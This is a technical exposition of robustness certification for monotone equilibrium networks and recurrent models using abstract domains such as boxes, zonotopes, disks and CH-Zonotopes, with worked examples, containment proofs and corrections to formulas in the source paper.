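For convex shapes such as boxes and zonotopes, another proof does not need convergence. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous function that maps a closed, bounded, convex set into itself has a fixpoint in that set. If the layer has only one fixpoint for each input, the set must contain it. A forward-backward step has the same fixpoints as the layer for every positive α, so one-step containment proves that the set contains the layer's fixpoint even if α is too large for the solver to converge.

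### Comparing with an older shape

Some solver steps rotate the state while shrinking it, which the term Q − Qᵀ can cause in a monDEQ. For example, a step might turn the plane by 90 degrees and multiply all lengths by 0.9. If a box reaches 2 units from the centre horizontally and 1 unit vertically, the next box reaches 0.9 and 1.8 units, so it is too tall to fit inside the first. After another step, the box reaches 1.62 and 0.81 units and does fit inside the first. As the steps continue, each box fits inside the box from two steps earlier but never inside the one just before it.

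By Theorem B.1 of Müller and colleagues, if Sₙ₊ₖ lies inside Sₙ for some k ≥ 1, then Sₙ₊ₖ contains every fixpoint. The proof treats k steps of the solver as one step of a combined solver. This solver converges to the same fixpoint because it visits every k-th state of a convergent sequence. Running g# k times gives a sound transformer for it, so Theorem 3.1 applies. The implementation relies on this result when it compares each new shape with up to ten stored earlier ones.

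The several-step test requires convergence, even for convex shapes. For the layer ReLU(x − 4z) with x = 1 and α = 0.4, at the limit of the permitted range, the forward-backward update is z ← ReLU(0.4 − z). This maps the interval [0.3, 0.4] to [0, 0.1], and a second step maps it back to [0.3, 0.4]. The test succeeds, but the layer's fixpoint, 0.2, lies outside both intervals. Brouwer's theorem guarantees only a fixpoint of the two-step function, which here is a state in a cycle of length two. An implementation that uses step sizes above the convergence limit can therefore rely only on comparisons between consecutive shapes.

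### Tightening after containment

The first shape to pass the containment test is often loose, because a large shape has more room to shrink. Further abstract steps can tighten it. By Theorem 3.3, if a shape S contains every fixpoint for the inputs in X, then so does g#(X, S), a property Müller and colleagues call fixpoint set preservation.

The first of the proof's two parts shows that a solver step maps the limit z* of a run to itself. Suppose instead that the step moved z* by some distance d > 0. Müller and colleagues assume that g is locally Lipschitz, so near z* a step multiplies the distance between two states by at most some constant L. A step from a state within ε of z* would then land at least d − Lε away from z*. If ε is smaller than d/(L + 1), this distance exceeds ε, so the solver could never stay within ε of z* for two consecutive states. This contradicts the assumption that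 the run converges to z*.

The second part follows from the soundness of g#. If the fixpoint for x lies in S, then its image under g lies in g#(X, S). That image is the fixpoint itself, so the fixpoint lies in g#(X, S).

Ordinary continuity would also be enough for the first part, but some such condition is necessary. For example, an update that halves every positive number and sends 0 to 1 converges to 0 from any start in [0, 1], but 0 is not a fixed point. A sound abstract step from the shape {0} could return {1} and lose the limit. The splitting methods avoid this problem because they are built from linear maps and ReLU, which are Lipschitz.

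In the one-number network, the interval [1.65, 2.35] becomes [1.725, 2.275] after one tightening step. After five steps it is about [1.795, 2.205], so each bound is within 0.005 of the exact one.

These intervals are nested, but in general a new shape can stick out of the previous one because the ReLU rule for zonotopes is not monotone. A smaller input shape can produce an output shape that is not inside the one for the larger input. Suppose the two coordinates of a state just before ReLU are y + 5 and y. If y ranges from −2 to 2, the rule bounds ReLU(y) between y/2 and y/2 + 1. If y ranges only from −1 to 2, it bounds ReLU(y) between 2y/3 and 2y/3 + 2/3. At y = −1, the lower limit is −½ for the larger range and −⅔ for the smaller one. The point (4, −⅔) is therefore in the shape for the smaller range but not in the shape for the larger one.

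Theorem 3.3 covers such cases because it does not require the new shape to be smaller. Every shape after containment encloses the fixpoint set, so the certifier can test the postcondition on each one and needs only one success. On an 87-neuron digit classifier, Müller and colleagues certified 30 of 100 images with free tightening, but none when they required the shape used for the proof to lie inside its predecessor.

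Tightening must preserve the whole solver state. Peaceman-Rachford splitting has an auxiliary variable u whose final value depends on α, so the shape has to enclose u as well as z, and α must stay fixed. Forward-backward splitting has no auxiliary variable, and its step maps each fixpoint to itself whether or not the solver would converge. Müller and colleagues prove that after containment, forward-backward splitting can tighten the shape with any α from 0 to 1, and α may change between steps.

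### Why containment may never happen

The convergence guarantee applies to individual states and does not ensure that a shape will ever lie inside an earlier one. If the analysis of the one-number network starts from the single state 0, the intervals are [0.9, 1.1], [1.35, 1.65], [1.575, 1.925] and so on. They approach [1.8, 2.2], but their upper bound rises at every step, so none of them lies inside an earlier one. Starting from z = 2, the fixpoint of the central input, does not help, because the intervals [1.9, 2.1], [1.85, 2.15] and so on grow outwards towards [1.8, 2.2]. The abstract steps in both sequences are exact, so more precise shapes would not help either. The interval [1.5, 2.5] worked because it was already larger than the fixpoint set, which is why the certifier enlarges its shapes in a step called expansion.

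The shapes can also grow without limit even though every run of the solver converges. For example, a step that rotates the plane by 45 degrees and multiplies all lengths by 0.9 brings any two states closer together. But the new box must contain the rotated one, which makes a square box about 1.41 times as wide before the contraction. The width therefore grows by a factor of 0.9 × 1.41, or about 1.27, at each step, and after ten steps the box is about 11 times as wide as it was. Zonotopes do not have this problem, but they also diverge if the precision they lose at ReLU outweighs the contraction.

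Finally, the analyser may fail to detect that one shape lies inside another. An exact test is too slow for high-dimensional zonotopes, so the analyser uses a faster test that sometimes misses a containment.

In all these cases the certifier returns no certificate, so it loses precision but remains sound. Kleene iteration has similar weaknesses. Müller and colleagues found containment with Peaceman-Rachford splitting for every image they tried, 100 for each of seven networks, but they have no theorem that predicts this.

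### Reciprocal square roots

Müller and colleagues also apply their method to a small numerical program, where it is possible to compare the results with the exact answer. The program uses Householder's method to compute 1/√x:

```
root(x):
    s = 1/8
    while s <= 0 or |s*s - 1/x| >= 1e-8:
        h = 1 - x*s*s
        s = s + s*(h/2 + 3*h*h/8)
    return s
```

The number h measures how far s is from the answer. Since xs² = 1 − h, the exact answer is

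1/√x = s/√(1 − h) = s·(1 + h/2 + 3h²/8 + …),

and each pass keeps the first three terms of the series. For x = 16, s moves from 0.125 through 0.198, 0.2453 and 0.249996 towards 0.25.

This update has fixpoints other than 1/√x, such as s = 0, so the program does not meet the uniqueness condition for arbitrary starting states. The proof of Theorem 3.1 still works because the analysis starts from s = 1/8. For every x between 16 and 25, the run from there rises towards 1/√x and never overshoots, because the terms the update leaves out are all positive. Each shape Sₙ contains the n-th state of this run, which is all the proof needs.

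Both analyses in the comparison use zonotopes. Kleene iteration has the benefit of unrolling and joins only when it cannot rule out that the loop exits. The table gives the resulting intervals for 1/s, which approximates √x:

| Enclosure | x from 16 to 20 | x from 16 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact square roots | 4.000 to 4.472 | 4.000 to 5.000 |
| New method, fixpoints | 3.983 to 4.493 | 3.887 to 5.104 |
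| New method, returned values | 3.982 to 4.495 | 3.885 to 5.106 |
| Kleene iteration | 3.738 to 4.520 | 0 to ∞ |

For inputs from 16 to 20, the new method took 10 iterations, and its enclosure of the fixpoints is 8 percent wider than the exact range. Kleene iteration took 30 iterations, and its interval is 66 percent wider than the exact range. Most of that interval's excess is below 4, which the program never reaches, because s is always less than 1/√x, so 1/s is always greater than √x, which is at least 4. The joins therefore added true intermediate states and also preserved errors from earlier, looser shapes that further steps might otherwise have reduced.

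For inputs from 16 to 25, the new method needed 18 iterations and produced an interval 22 percent too wide, while Kleene iteration diverged. The update partly explains this divergence. From a positive start, it converges only if s is below about 1.53/√x, which is 0.306 for x = 25. Above this value, s grows without limit. Joined shapes never shrink, so once one contains a state with s above 0.306 and x = 25, no later step can remove that state, and the enclosure must become unbounded.

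### From exact fixpoints to returned values

The program stops slightly before it reaches 1/√x, so an enclosure of the exact fixpoints might miss the number it returns. The exit test limits the difference. Write t for 1/√x and ε for the tolerance, here 10⁻⁸. When the program returns s, it has checked that s > 0 and |s² − t²| < ε. Since s and t are both positive, |s − t| is less than s + t, and therefore

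(s − t)² ≤ |s − t|·(s + t) = |s² − t²| < ε.

So s differs from t by less than √ε, which is 0.0001. Extending the enclosure of the fixpoints by √ε at both ends covers every value the program can return.

Applying this to the table requires converting the interval for the square root back into an interval for s. For inputs from 16 to 20, the range 3.983 to 4.493 becomes about 0.2226 to 0.2511. Widening this by 0.0001 on each side and taking reciprocals again gives the third row of the table, up to rounding. This row is the fairer comparison with Kleene iteration, which also bounds the values the program returns. The difference between the two methods hardly changes.

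The margin √ε is far larger than necessary. Dividing |s² − t²| < ε by s + t shows that the error is less than ε/t = ε√x, which is at most 5·10⁻⁸ for these inputs. But √ε is simpler and does not depend on x.

A network's solver needs a different margin because its exit test compares two successive states. If each step multiplies distances by at most κ < 1, the bound r/(1 − κ) from the previous section applies, with the solver's tolerance as r. Enlarging the enclosure by this bound in every direction covers the states that the program returns in exact arithmetic. Müller and colleagues do not add this margin for networks, so their robustness certificates apply to the exact fixpoints.

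## Choosing how to represent sets of states

The containment method works with any abstract domain, but the choice of domain determines whether it finds a proof in reasonable time, or at all. Researchers designed most domains for layered networks, which, as Singh and colleagues note, typically have no loops. To handle a solver's loop, a domain must meet three requirements. Pushing a shape through one more step must stay fast, even after many steps. Testing whether one shape lies inside another must also be fast, although verifying layered networks never requires this test. Finally, each step must add few unreachable states, because later steps carry them forward and may multiply them.

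### What each domain costs

Besides boxes and zonotopes, the relevant domains are linear-bound polyhedra, used by DeepPoly and the closely related CROWN, and disks, which enclose pairs of coordinates in circles. The table gives the computational complexity for p state coordinates and L solver steps, omitting constant factors. The figures are from Müller and colleagues, except in the disk row, which counts the operations for an update that keeps the pairs separate.

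| Domain | Cost of L steps | Cost of a containment check |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Lp² | p |
| Disks | Lp | p |
| Zonotope | L²p³ | exact: co-NP-complete; approximate: p⁶ to L³p⁶ |
| Linear-bound polyhedra | L²p³ | needs a co-NP-hard projection first |
| CH-Zonotope (a zonotope plus a box) | Lp³ | p³ |

A box step multiplies a p × p matrix by a vector of p interval widths, which takes p² operations. A zonotope step takes more operations because ReLU can add a new error term for every coordinate. After n steps there may be np terms, and the next matrix multiplication takes np³ operations, so L steps take on the order of L²p³. For p = 100 and L = 50, these formulas give 500,000 operations for boxes and 2.5 billion for zonotopes. A single approximate containment check takes at least 10¹² operations, and the analysis may need one after every step. Müller and colleagues consider such checks intractable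 above about 50 dimensions.

Older domains from program analysis do not help. According to Singh and colleagues, octagons are as imprecise as boxes on the affine part of a layer and take more computation. General polyhedra are precise, but their best transformer for ReLU takes exponential time.

In a single pass, the domains can be close in precision. Singh and colleagues analyse a small network whose first output should always exceed its second. Boxes bound the first output between 0.6 and 2.3 and the second between −1.3 and 1.6, and these intervals overlap, so they don't prove the property. Zonotopes give a lower bound of 0.11 on the difference between the outputs, and linear bounds give 0.2. Boxes can also prove the property if the analyser subtracts the outputs before bounding them. The difference is 1.5 − s₁ + 2s₂, and the hidden neurons satisfy s₁ ≤ 1.3 and s₂ ≥ 0, so the difference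 is at least 0.2. The domains differ much more in precision when a step is repeated many times.

### Why zonotopes are hard to compare

*On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem* (Kulmburg and Althoff, 2021) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide in every case whether one zonotope lies inside another. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is a point of the first zonotope that lies outside the second. A point v lies in a zonotope with centre c and matrix G if v = c + Ge for some vector e with entries between −1 and 1, and a linear program can check whether such an e exists. No short proof is known that works for every "yes" answer. The first zonotope lies inside the second if all its corners do, but it can have exponentially many corners. A p-dimensional cube has 2ᵖ, and the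 paper proves that the problem is already hard when the first zonotope is a cube.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* describes an equivalence that shows how awkward this is for a certifier. Take two zonotopes centred at zero, the inner one with columns gᵢ′ and the outer one with columns gᵢ. In a direction v, they extend as far as Σ|v·gᵢ′| and Σ|v·gᵢ|. The inner zonotope therefore fits exactly when

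Σ|v·gᵢ′| − Σ|v·gᵢ| ≤ 0 for every v.

Since |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), the left side is a two-layer ReLU network with input v. An exact containment check therefore means verifying another neural network, and the certifier would have to do this repeatedly. Listing all corners takes time that grows like n^(p−1) for n error terms (*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, 2025).

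The containment problem becomes easy if the outer shape is given as a list of inequalities, because the analyser can then compute how far the inner shape extends in each inequality's direction. But a zonotope with m error terms in p dimensions can have up to 2·C(m, p−1) facets, each with its own inequality. In 87 dimensions, the maximum is 174 facets with 87 error terms and about 3 × 10⁵¹ with 174 error terms. *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes* (2024) proves that the problem is hard even for zonotopes with at most twice as many error terms as dimensions. The CH-Zonotope's check is fast because it relies on a matrix with exactly p independent error terms.

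A certifier can use an approximate check as long as it never accepts a shape that sticks out. The linear program in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) looks for a matrix Γ and a vector β with

G′ = GΓ,  c′ − c = Gβ,  and |Γ|·1 + |β| ≤ 1 in every row,

where c′ and G′ belong to the inner zonotope and |Γ|·1 is the vector of row sums of absolute values. If they exist, every inner point c′ + G′e equals c + G(β + Γe), and the entries of β + Γe lie between −1 and 1, so the point is in the outer zonotope. If they do not exist, the inner zonotope may still fit. Müller and colleagues report that this test loses almost nothing in up to 10 dimensions. But Γ has one unknown for every pair of inner and outer error terms, which is 10,000 unknowns for two zonotopes with 100 terms each.

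Recent faster approximations do not solve the certifier's problem. *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that either finds a point of the inner shape outside the outer one or reports that the inner shape fits after the outer one is enlarged by a factor of order √(p/log p). No polynomial-time algorithm can do better in general if it can only test whether individual points belong to the outer shape. For p = 87, √(p/log p) is about 4.4, before a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. To prove true containment this way, the certifier would need a step that shrinks the shape by a factor of several. The algorithm is also randomised and has a small chance of reporting a false containment, so its answer is not a proof.

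### Why linear bounds need a projection

Linear bounds describe the state in terms of the network's input, for example x₁ − 1 ≤ z₁ ≤ x₁ + x₂. The resulting polyhedron includes the input coordinates, but the containment test concerns only the state, so the analyser must project the polyhedron onto the state by eliminating every input coordinate. The textbook method eliminates a variable by combining each of its lower bounds with each of its upper bounds. Each elimination can roughly square the number of inequalities, and a small digit image has 784 variables to eliminate.

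Zonotopes are also projections, of a cube with one dimension for each error term, so the two domains share much of the same difficulty. Keeping only an interval for each state coordinate would avoid the elimination but turn the polyhedron into a box.

### How boxes grow while states contract

Boxes take little computation to propagate and compare, but they may not be precise enough. The previous section described a rotation that makes boxes larger even though it brings states closer together. This is called the wrapping effect. Each step rotates the box, and the analyser encloses the result in a larger axis-aligned box, which the next step then rotates.

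Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example with exact growth rates. Its state h has two coordinates, starts at zero and changes by

h ← Uh + bx,  U = 0.6·[1, 1; −1, 1],  b = (½, ½),

where each step receives a new number x between −ε and ε. The matrix U turns the plane by 45 degrees and multiplies lengths by 0.6·√2, or about 0.85. The true states therefore never get further from zero than ε/(√2·(1 − 0.6√2)), about 4.67ε.

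A box step adds the absolute values in each row of U. If the box extends r in each direction, the next one extends 0.6r + 0.6r + ε/2 = 1.2r + ε/2. After t steps, this gives

r = 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1).

After 6 steps the box already extends further than any true state, and after 50 steps it extends about 23,000ε. No finite box can pass the containment test, because that would require 1.2r + ε/2 ≤ r.

The error comes from forgetting signs between steps. Two steps together multiply the state by

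U² = [0, 0.72; −0.72, 0].

Bounding the steps together would shrink the box to 0.72 times its original size, while bounding them separately enlarges it to 1.44 times. An analyser could avoid this problem in a linear loop by merging steps, but the ReLU between steps prevents this in a network's solver.

A disk avoids this problem because a rotated disk is still a disk. Its radius follows ρ ← 0.85ρ + 0.71ε and stays below 4.67ε. A disk of radius 5ε around zero passes the containment test at once, since the next radius is 4.95ε. An unreduced zonotope is exact here, but it gains an error term at every step. Analysers usually limit the number of terms by moving some of them into a box. Xie and Alanwar prove that on linear updates with fixed matrices, such a zonotope is never wider than the result of box analysis. But if all the terms are moved into the box, the zonotope is just that box, so it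 diverges in this example.

### When a domain loses nothing over time

Xie and Alanwar separate two sources of imprecision. The analyser may enclose a single step too loosely, or it may use the tightest possible shape at every step and still end up with a shape that is too large. They call a domain exact in time if the second problem never occurs, meaning that composing the tightest steps gives the tightest shape around the reachable states.

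Boxes give exact bounds on each coordinate at every step when the update multiplies the state by a matrix with no negative entries, provided that the matrix entries and the added inputs vary independently within given intervals. The largest values of the old coordinates then produce the largest values of all the new ones, and likewise for the smallest, so the upper and lower corners of the box are both reachable states. If the matrix has a negative entry, one new coordinate may be largest when an old coordinate is small, while another is largest when that same old coordinate is large.

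Disks lose some precision over successive steps, but the loss does not accumulate if each step adds one real input and its rotation and scaling are known exactly, even if these differ from step to step. The disk's radius is then at most π/2 times the largest distance from its centre to a reachable state. No constant bound holds if only a set of possible rotations is known for a step, for example because the rotation depends on the perturbed input. The bound also applies only to the radius, so a disk can still be much looser than a box in a particular direction.

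### Recurrent models over unbounded contexts

These results matter for recurrent models, which read text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and store what they have read in a fixed-size state. These models take a new input at each step, whereas a solver iterates towards a fixpoint for one input. But a certificate that holds for texts of any length, like a certificate for a solver, requires a shape that further steps do not enlarge.

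In Mamba, a widely used design of this kind, each coordinate of the state follows its own update h ← ah + u. The decay a lies between 0 and 1, and both a and u depend on the current text. If a lies in [a_lo, a_hi] with centre a_c and radius a_r, and u lies within u_r of u_c, the box for h has centre c and radius r with

c ← a_c·c + u_c,  r ← a_hi·r + a_r|c| + u_r.

If a_hi is below 1, both converge, and the limit box has

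c* = u_c/(1 − a_c),  r* = (a_r|c*| + u_r)/(1 − a_hi).

Once the state is in this box, no permitted input can move it out. With a = 0.5 and u between 0.9 and 1.1, the formula gives c* = 2 and r* = 0.2, which is the interval from 1.8 to 2.2 that contains the fixpoints of the one-number network from earlier sections. If a can vary between 0.4 and 0.6, the limit box runs from 1.25 to 2.75, but the reachable states stay below 2.75 and eventually above 1.5, so the formula is sound but not always tight.

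Xie and Alanwar extended the formula to deep networks that read a passage repeated any number of times, where an attacker may alter each copy differently. They tested their theory on small two-layer models that classify film reviews as positive or negative, placing up to 4,096 tokens of neutral licence text before the review. They set the criteria for success before running the experiments. They measured imprecision by dividing the drop in the certified score margin by the drop that the model's gradients predict for very small perturbations. The models fell into three groups.

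| Update | Models | Behaviour of boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative and diagonal | Mamba, real-valued S4D, minGRU | no added loss over time, given the boxes for a and u |
| Complex and diagonal (each pair of coordinates rotates) | complex-valued S4D | can diverge |
| Gated (the state affects its own update through gates) | LSTM, GRU | grow until the activations limit them |

For the ten models in the non-negative group, the imprecision hardly changed between 256 and 4,096 tokens of context (by a factor of 0.69 to 1.06), but it was large at every length, with values from about 500 to 178,000. Exactness in time removes only the loss that the recurrence would add. The analyser still loses precision when it computes the boxes for a and u, and deeper layers can increase this loss.

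For the two complex-valued models, the imprecision of boxes was about 10⁶⁵ even with no added context. With 1,024 tokens of added context, the bounds exceeded the range of 64-bit numbers on almost every review. On the same models and reviews, disks kept the imprecision between 5,200 and 6,200 at every context length. With perturbations of size 10⁻⁸, disks certified 89 percent of the reviews for one model and 93.5 percent for the other in the limit of an infinite context.

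In tests that perturbed a single token in gated models, the largest perturbation that boxes could certify shrank as the token moved away from the end of the text. It fell to about a ten-thousandth of its initial value or less within 16 tokens, and from 128 tokens on, boxes certified nothing. The states themselves were converging on the typical review, while the box bounds expanded by a factor of about 1.2 to 2.3 per token.

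A constructed two-unit LSTM shows how this happens. It uses the matrix U from above inside a tanh, which prevents the box from growing without limit. But for every positive ε, the box approaches a width of at least 0.94. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the states in 2,000 simulated runs differed by only about 4 × 10⁻⁸.

Larger zonotopes did better on gated models, but not as well as predicted. Zonotopes with 2,048 error terms were predicted to keep at least a tenth of the initial certified size at a distance of 1,024 tokens on 80 percent of reviews. They did this on 14 to 58.5 percent of reviews for the LSTMs and on none for the GRUs. On real-valued S4D models, where boxes are exact in time, zonotopes with 256 terms gave a tenfold improvement for the nearest token but almost none at 512 tokens. At that distance they were worse than boxes on many reviews, because their approximations of the network's other operations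 lost more precision than they gained.

### Training for certificates of any length

None of the ordinarily trained models could be certified against synonym substitution, so Xie and Alanwar also trained models to make box proofs succeed. In their first study, Mamba and minGRU models lost their certificates when the context became infinite. They traced most of this loss to channels (state coordinates) with a decay very close to 1. In these two designs, such a channel takes in new information as slowly as it forgets the old. Its box therefore stays small on a short training text but still grows to its full limit over an infinite context. Training can thus reduce the measured error by slowing a channel down, without shrinking the limit box.

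The remedy is to compute the training penalty from bounds that cover any number of repetitions. With this penalty and a limit of 512 tokens on each channel's memory, minGRU models classified 83.7 percent of reviews correctly. They had certificates covering any number of copies of the context for 72.2 percent of reviews, only 2.8 points fewer than for the review alone. Mamba kept 99 percent of its certificates, but two of its three training runs ended below 78 percent accuracy.

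Forgetting explains part of this robustness. After 4,096 neutral words, these models retained no detectable trace of the review. The certificates also cover few kinds of context. The method certified 75.7 percent of reviews for minGRU and 85.5 percent for Mamba when the context was a single repeated token, but it certified none when the context could be any sequence drawn from a set of 8 or 64 tokens.

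### Matching the domain to the update

In practice, the domain should be precise enough to track the solver's update. For boxes, this can be checked by taking the matrix T for the linear part of a solver step, replacing each entry with its absolute value, and computing the spectral radius of the result (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues). If the spectral radius is below 1, a large enough box will pass the containment test, because ReLU never widens an interval. If it is 1 or more, boxes can succeed only if ReLU sets enough coordinates to zero. In the example with U, the spectral radius is 1.2, even though U shrinks every distance.

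For forward-backward splitting, T = (1 − α)I + αW. With a small step size α, the test succeeds exactly when W meets the matrix-measure condition of Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues. The monDEQ condition does not guarantee success. For example, W = [0, −5; 5, 0] satisfies it with m = 1, and with α = 1/26 each solver step brings states about 2 percent closer together while both neurons are active. The same step enlarges the box by a factor of 1 + 4α, or about 15 percent, and a smaller α slows this growth but does not stop it.

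Disks suit updates that rotate separate pairs of coordinates, but a monDEQ's matrix generally mixes all the coordinates. Zonotopes can represent the effect of such a matrix exactly and lose precision only at ReLU. To use them in a long loop, the certifier must limit the number of error terms without replacing the zonotope with a box, and it must avoid the general problem of checking whether one zonotope contains another. Müller and colleagues designed the CH-Zonotope to do both, because boxes proved too imprecise on trained monDEQs.

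## The CH-Zonotope and its containment check

CH-Zonotope is short for Containing-Hybrid-Zonotope. A hybrid zonotope is the sum of a zonotope and a box. Verifiers for layered networks already used these shapes, and Müller and colleagues adapted them to loops.

### A zonotope plus a box

In p dimensions, a CH-Zonotope is the set of all points

A v + diag(b) h + a,

where every entry of v and h ranges over [−1, 1]. The vector a is the centre, A is a matrix with p rows and any number k of columns, and diag(b) is the diagonal matrix with the non-negative entries b₁, …, bₚ. An entry of v can move several coordinates together, whereas an entry of h moves only one. Coordinate i therefore ranges over aᵢ ± (|Aᵢ₁| + … + |Aᵢₖ| + bᵢ).

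A CH-Zonotope is proper if A is square and invertible. Without its box part, it is then a parallelotope, the p-dimensional counterpart of a parallelogram. The box part brings the number of error terms to 2p, twice as many as a parallelotope or a box has alone, so a proper CH-Zonotope can fit a set of states more closely than either.

Take as an example the shape with

A = [2, 1, 1; 1, 2, −1],  b = (½, ½),  a = (0, 0).

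Both coordinates range from −4.5 to 4.5. The shape is improper because A has three columns in two dimensions.

### Affine maps and ReLU

An affine map that sends x to Wx + w turns the points of the shape into WA v + W diag(b) h + Wa + w. The matrix W diag(b) is usually not diagonal, so the box errors have to become ordinary columns:

A ← [WA, W diag(b)],  b ← 0,  a ← Wa + w.

This loses no precision, but it adds p columns to A.

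For ReLU, the analyser first computes the range [l, u] of each coordinate y. If l ≥ 0, the coordinate stays as it is, and if u ≤ 0, it becomes zero. If the range crosses zero, the analyser uses the DeepZ rule from earlier, ReLU(y) = λy + μ + μe for some e in [−1, 1]. λ and μ follow from bounding the difference ReLU(y) − λy for a slope λ between 0 and 1. This difference is −λy for negative y and (1 − λ)y for positive y. Its minimum is 0, at y = 0, and its maximum is the larger of its values at the two ends of the range, −λl and (1 − λ)u. Increasing λ raises the first and lowers the second, so the maximum is smallest when the two are equal, at λ = u/(u − l). The maximum is then −ul/(u − l), and the offset μ is half of this.

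DeepZ stores e as a new column. Since e affects only one coordinate, a CH-Zonotope can store it in the box. The analyser multiplies row i of A by λ and sets

bᵢ ← λbᵢ + μ,  aᵢ ← λaᵢ + μ.

ReLU therefore adds no columns, though the next affine map will turn the box into columns anyway.

Müller and colleagues print the new centre as a + μ, without multiplying a by the slope λ, which would be unsound. Suppose y ranges from −3 to 1, so its centre a is −1, λ is ¼ and μ is ⅜. The correct formula, λa + μ, gives a range from −0.75 to 1. The printed formula gives −1.5 to 0.25, although ReLU(y) can be as large as 1.

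They also write that ReLU never makes a proper shape improper. This is false if a coordinate is always negative, because ReLU then sets that coordinate's row of A to zero. The certifier is unaffected because it makes the shape proper again before using it as the outer shape in a containment test.

### Consolidation

To keep A from growing, the certifier periodically replaces it with a square matrix. It chooses an invertible p × p matrix B, whose columns serve as new directions. Any column g of A equals B(B⁻¹g), so multiplying g by an error term changes its i-th coordinate in the new directions by at most |(B⁻¹g)ᵢ|. Adding these bounds over all columns gives

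c = |B⁻¹A|1,

where the bars take the absolute value of each entry and 1 is a vector of ones. Every point A v therefore equals B t for some t with |tᵢ| ≤ cᵢ, and the matrix B diag(c) encloses them all. Its i-th column is the i-th column of B multiplied by cᵢ. The box b and the centre a do not change. Each bound cᵢ is attained for some choice of signs in v, so no smaller multiples of the same directions would be enough.

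In the example, a suitable choice is B = [1, 1; 1, −1]. Then

B⁻¹A = [1.5, 1.5, 0; 0.5, −0.5, 1],

so c = (3, 2), and the new matrix is [3, 2; 3, −2]. Leaving out the box part, the area grows from 36 to 48. The smallest axis-aligned box around the same points has an area of 64.

Equation 4 in Müller and colleagues, which defines this step, has the product in the wrong order. It is printed as diag(c)B, which scales the rows of B, but their text and proof scale the columns. In the example, row scaling would give [3, 3; 2, −2]. The resulting shape excludes the point (3, 3), the sum of the first two columns of A, because reaching it would take an error term of 1.25.

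The new matrix is invertible only if every cᵢ is positive. A coefficient is zero if A has no extent in that direction, for example because ReLU holds a neuron at zero. An implementation must then replace the zero with a small positive number. The expansion step does this automatically when it adds a constant to every coefficient.

Consolidation also replaces the old error terms with new ones independent of the input's. This loses some precision, but the containment proof depends on it. The proof starts from any input in X and any state in Sₙ, so the next abstract step must cover every such pair. If the state still shared error terms with the input, the step would leave some out.

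### Choosing the directions

Müller and colleagues take B from a principal component analysis (PCA) of the columns of A. The first direction is the one along which the columns extend furthest, measured by the sum of squares. Each later direction is chosen the same way from those perpendicular to the earlier ones. These directions are the eigenvectors of AAᵀ. In the example, AAᵀ is [6, 3; 3, 6], with eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the directions have length 1, B⁻¹ is the transpose of B.

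They chose PCA because Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff found in a 2017 comparison that it gave the tightest enclosures among the methods fast enough for high dimensions. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024), which uses zonotopes to represent many possible trained models at once, explains the result geometrically. The shape is closer to a box in rotated coordinates, so a box encloses it more tightly.

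The advantage may be small, however. *Robust explicit model predictive control for hybrid linear systems with parameter uncertainties* (2023) compared several reduction methods, including PCA, on a simulated pendulum near a wall and found very similar volumes, which suggests that the geometry of the sets mattered more than the method. In the small example, keeping the columns (2, 1) and (1, 2) as directions and absorbing the third column into them also gives an area of 48.

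Volume right after a reduction is an incomplete measure of how tight an enclosure is, because the next step may stretch one enclosure more than another. Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, therefore look one step ahead and decide separately for each surplus column g whether to absorb it into a basis B, as in consolidation, or enclose it in an axis-aligned box. If the next step multiplies the state by M, absorbing g gives a total width equal to the sum of the entries of |MB||B⁻¹g|, and boxing it gives the sum of the entries of |M||g|. They choose the option with the smaller sum.

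On eleven scenarios for nonlinear dynamical systems, this approach usually gave tighter final sets than the best single method and took about 10 percent longer on average. It did worse on some systems where the prediction of the next step was inaccurate.

A CH-Zonotope could use the same idea, because a boxed column can go into b. Müller and colleagues instead absorb every column into A. The gain might not carry over, though, because Krsmanović and colleagues tested shapes with at least three error terms per dimension, and a proper CH-Zonotope has only two.

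### The containment test

Let the outer shape be proper, with matrix A, box b and centre a. Let the inner shape have A′, b′ and a′, where A′ may have any number of columns. By Theorem 4.2 of Müller and colleagues, the inner shape lies inside the outer one if every row satisfies

|A⁻¹A′|1 + |A⁻¹ diag(d)|1 ≤ 1,  where d = max(0, |a′ − a| + b′ − b).

The first term contains the consolidation coefficients of A′ in the directions of A. Its i-th entry is the fraction of the outer shape's i-th column needed to cover the inner zonotope. The certifier does not have to consolidate the inner shape, because the test needs only the coefficients.

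The vector d measures what the outer box cannot cover. In each coordinate, the inner box has half-width b′ᵢ, and the shift between the centres adds |a′ᵢ − aᵢ|. The outer box covers bᵢ of this total. The outer zonotope must cover any remainder, and the second term is the additional fraction of each of its columns that this requires.

The proof constructs the outer error terms for an arbitrary inner point:

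1. Take the point A′v′ + diag(b′)h′ + a′ and subtract the outer centre a. In coordinate i, the part diag(b′)h′ + a′ − a has size at most b′ᵢ + |a′ᵢ − aᵢ|.
2. Use the outer box to cover as much of this part as possible. The remainder r then satisfies |rᵢ| ≤ dᵢ.
3. Cover the rest with the outer zonotope, which requires Av = A′v′ + r. Since A is invertible, v = A⁻¹A′v′ + A⁻¹r.
4. The size of each entry of v is at most the left side of the test in that row. If this is at most 1, v is a permitted vector of error terms, so the point lies in the outer shape.

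Take the consolidated shape from the example as the outer one, with A = [3, 2; 3, −2], b = (½, ½) and a = (0, 0). The inverse of A is [1/6, 1/6; 1/4, −1/4]. Let the inner shape have

A′ = [2, 1; 1, −1],  b′ = (½, ¼),  a′ = (½, 0).

The columns of A⁻¹A′ are (½, ¼) and (0, ½), so the first term is (½, ¾). In the first coordinate, the boxes are equally wide and the centre has moved by ½, so d₁ = ½. In the second coordinate, the centre has not moved and the inner box is narrower, so d₂ = 0. The second term is therefore (1/12, 1/8). The two terms sum to (7/12, 7/8), and both entries are below 1, which proves containment.

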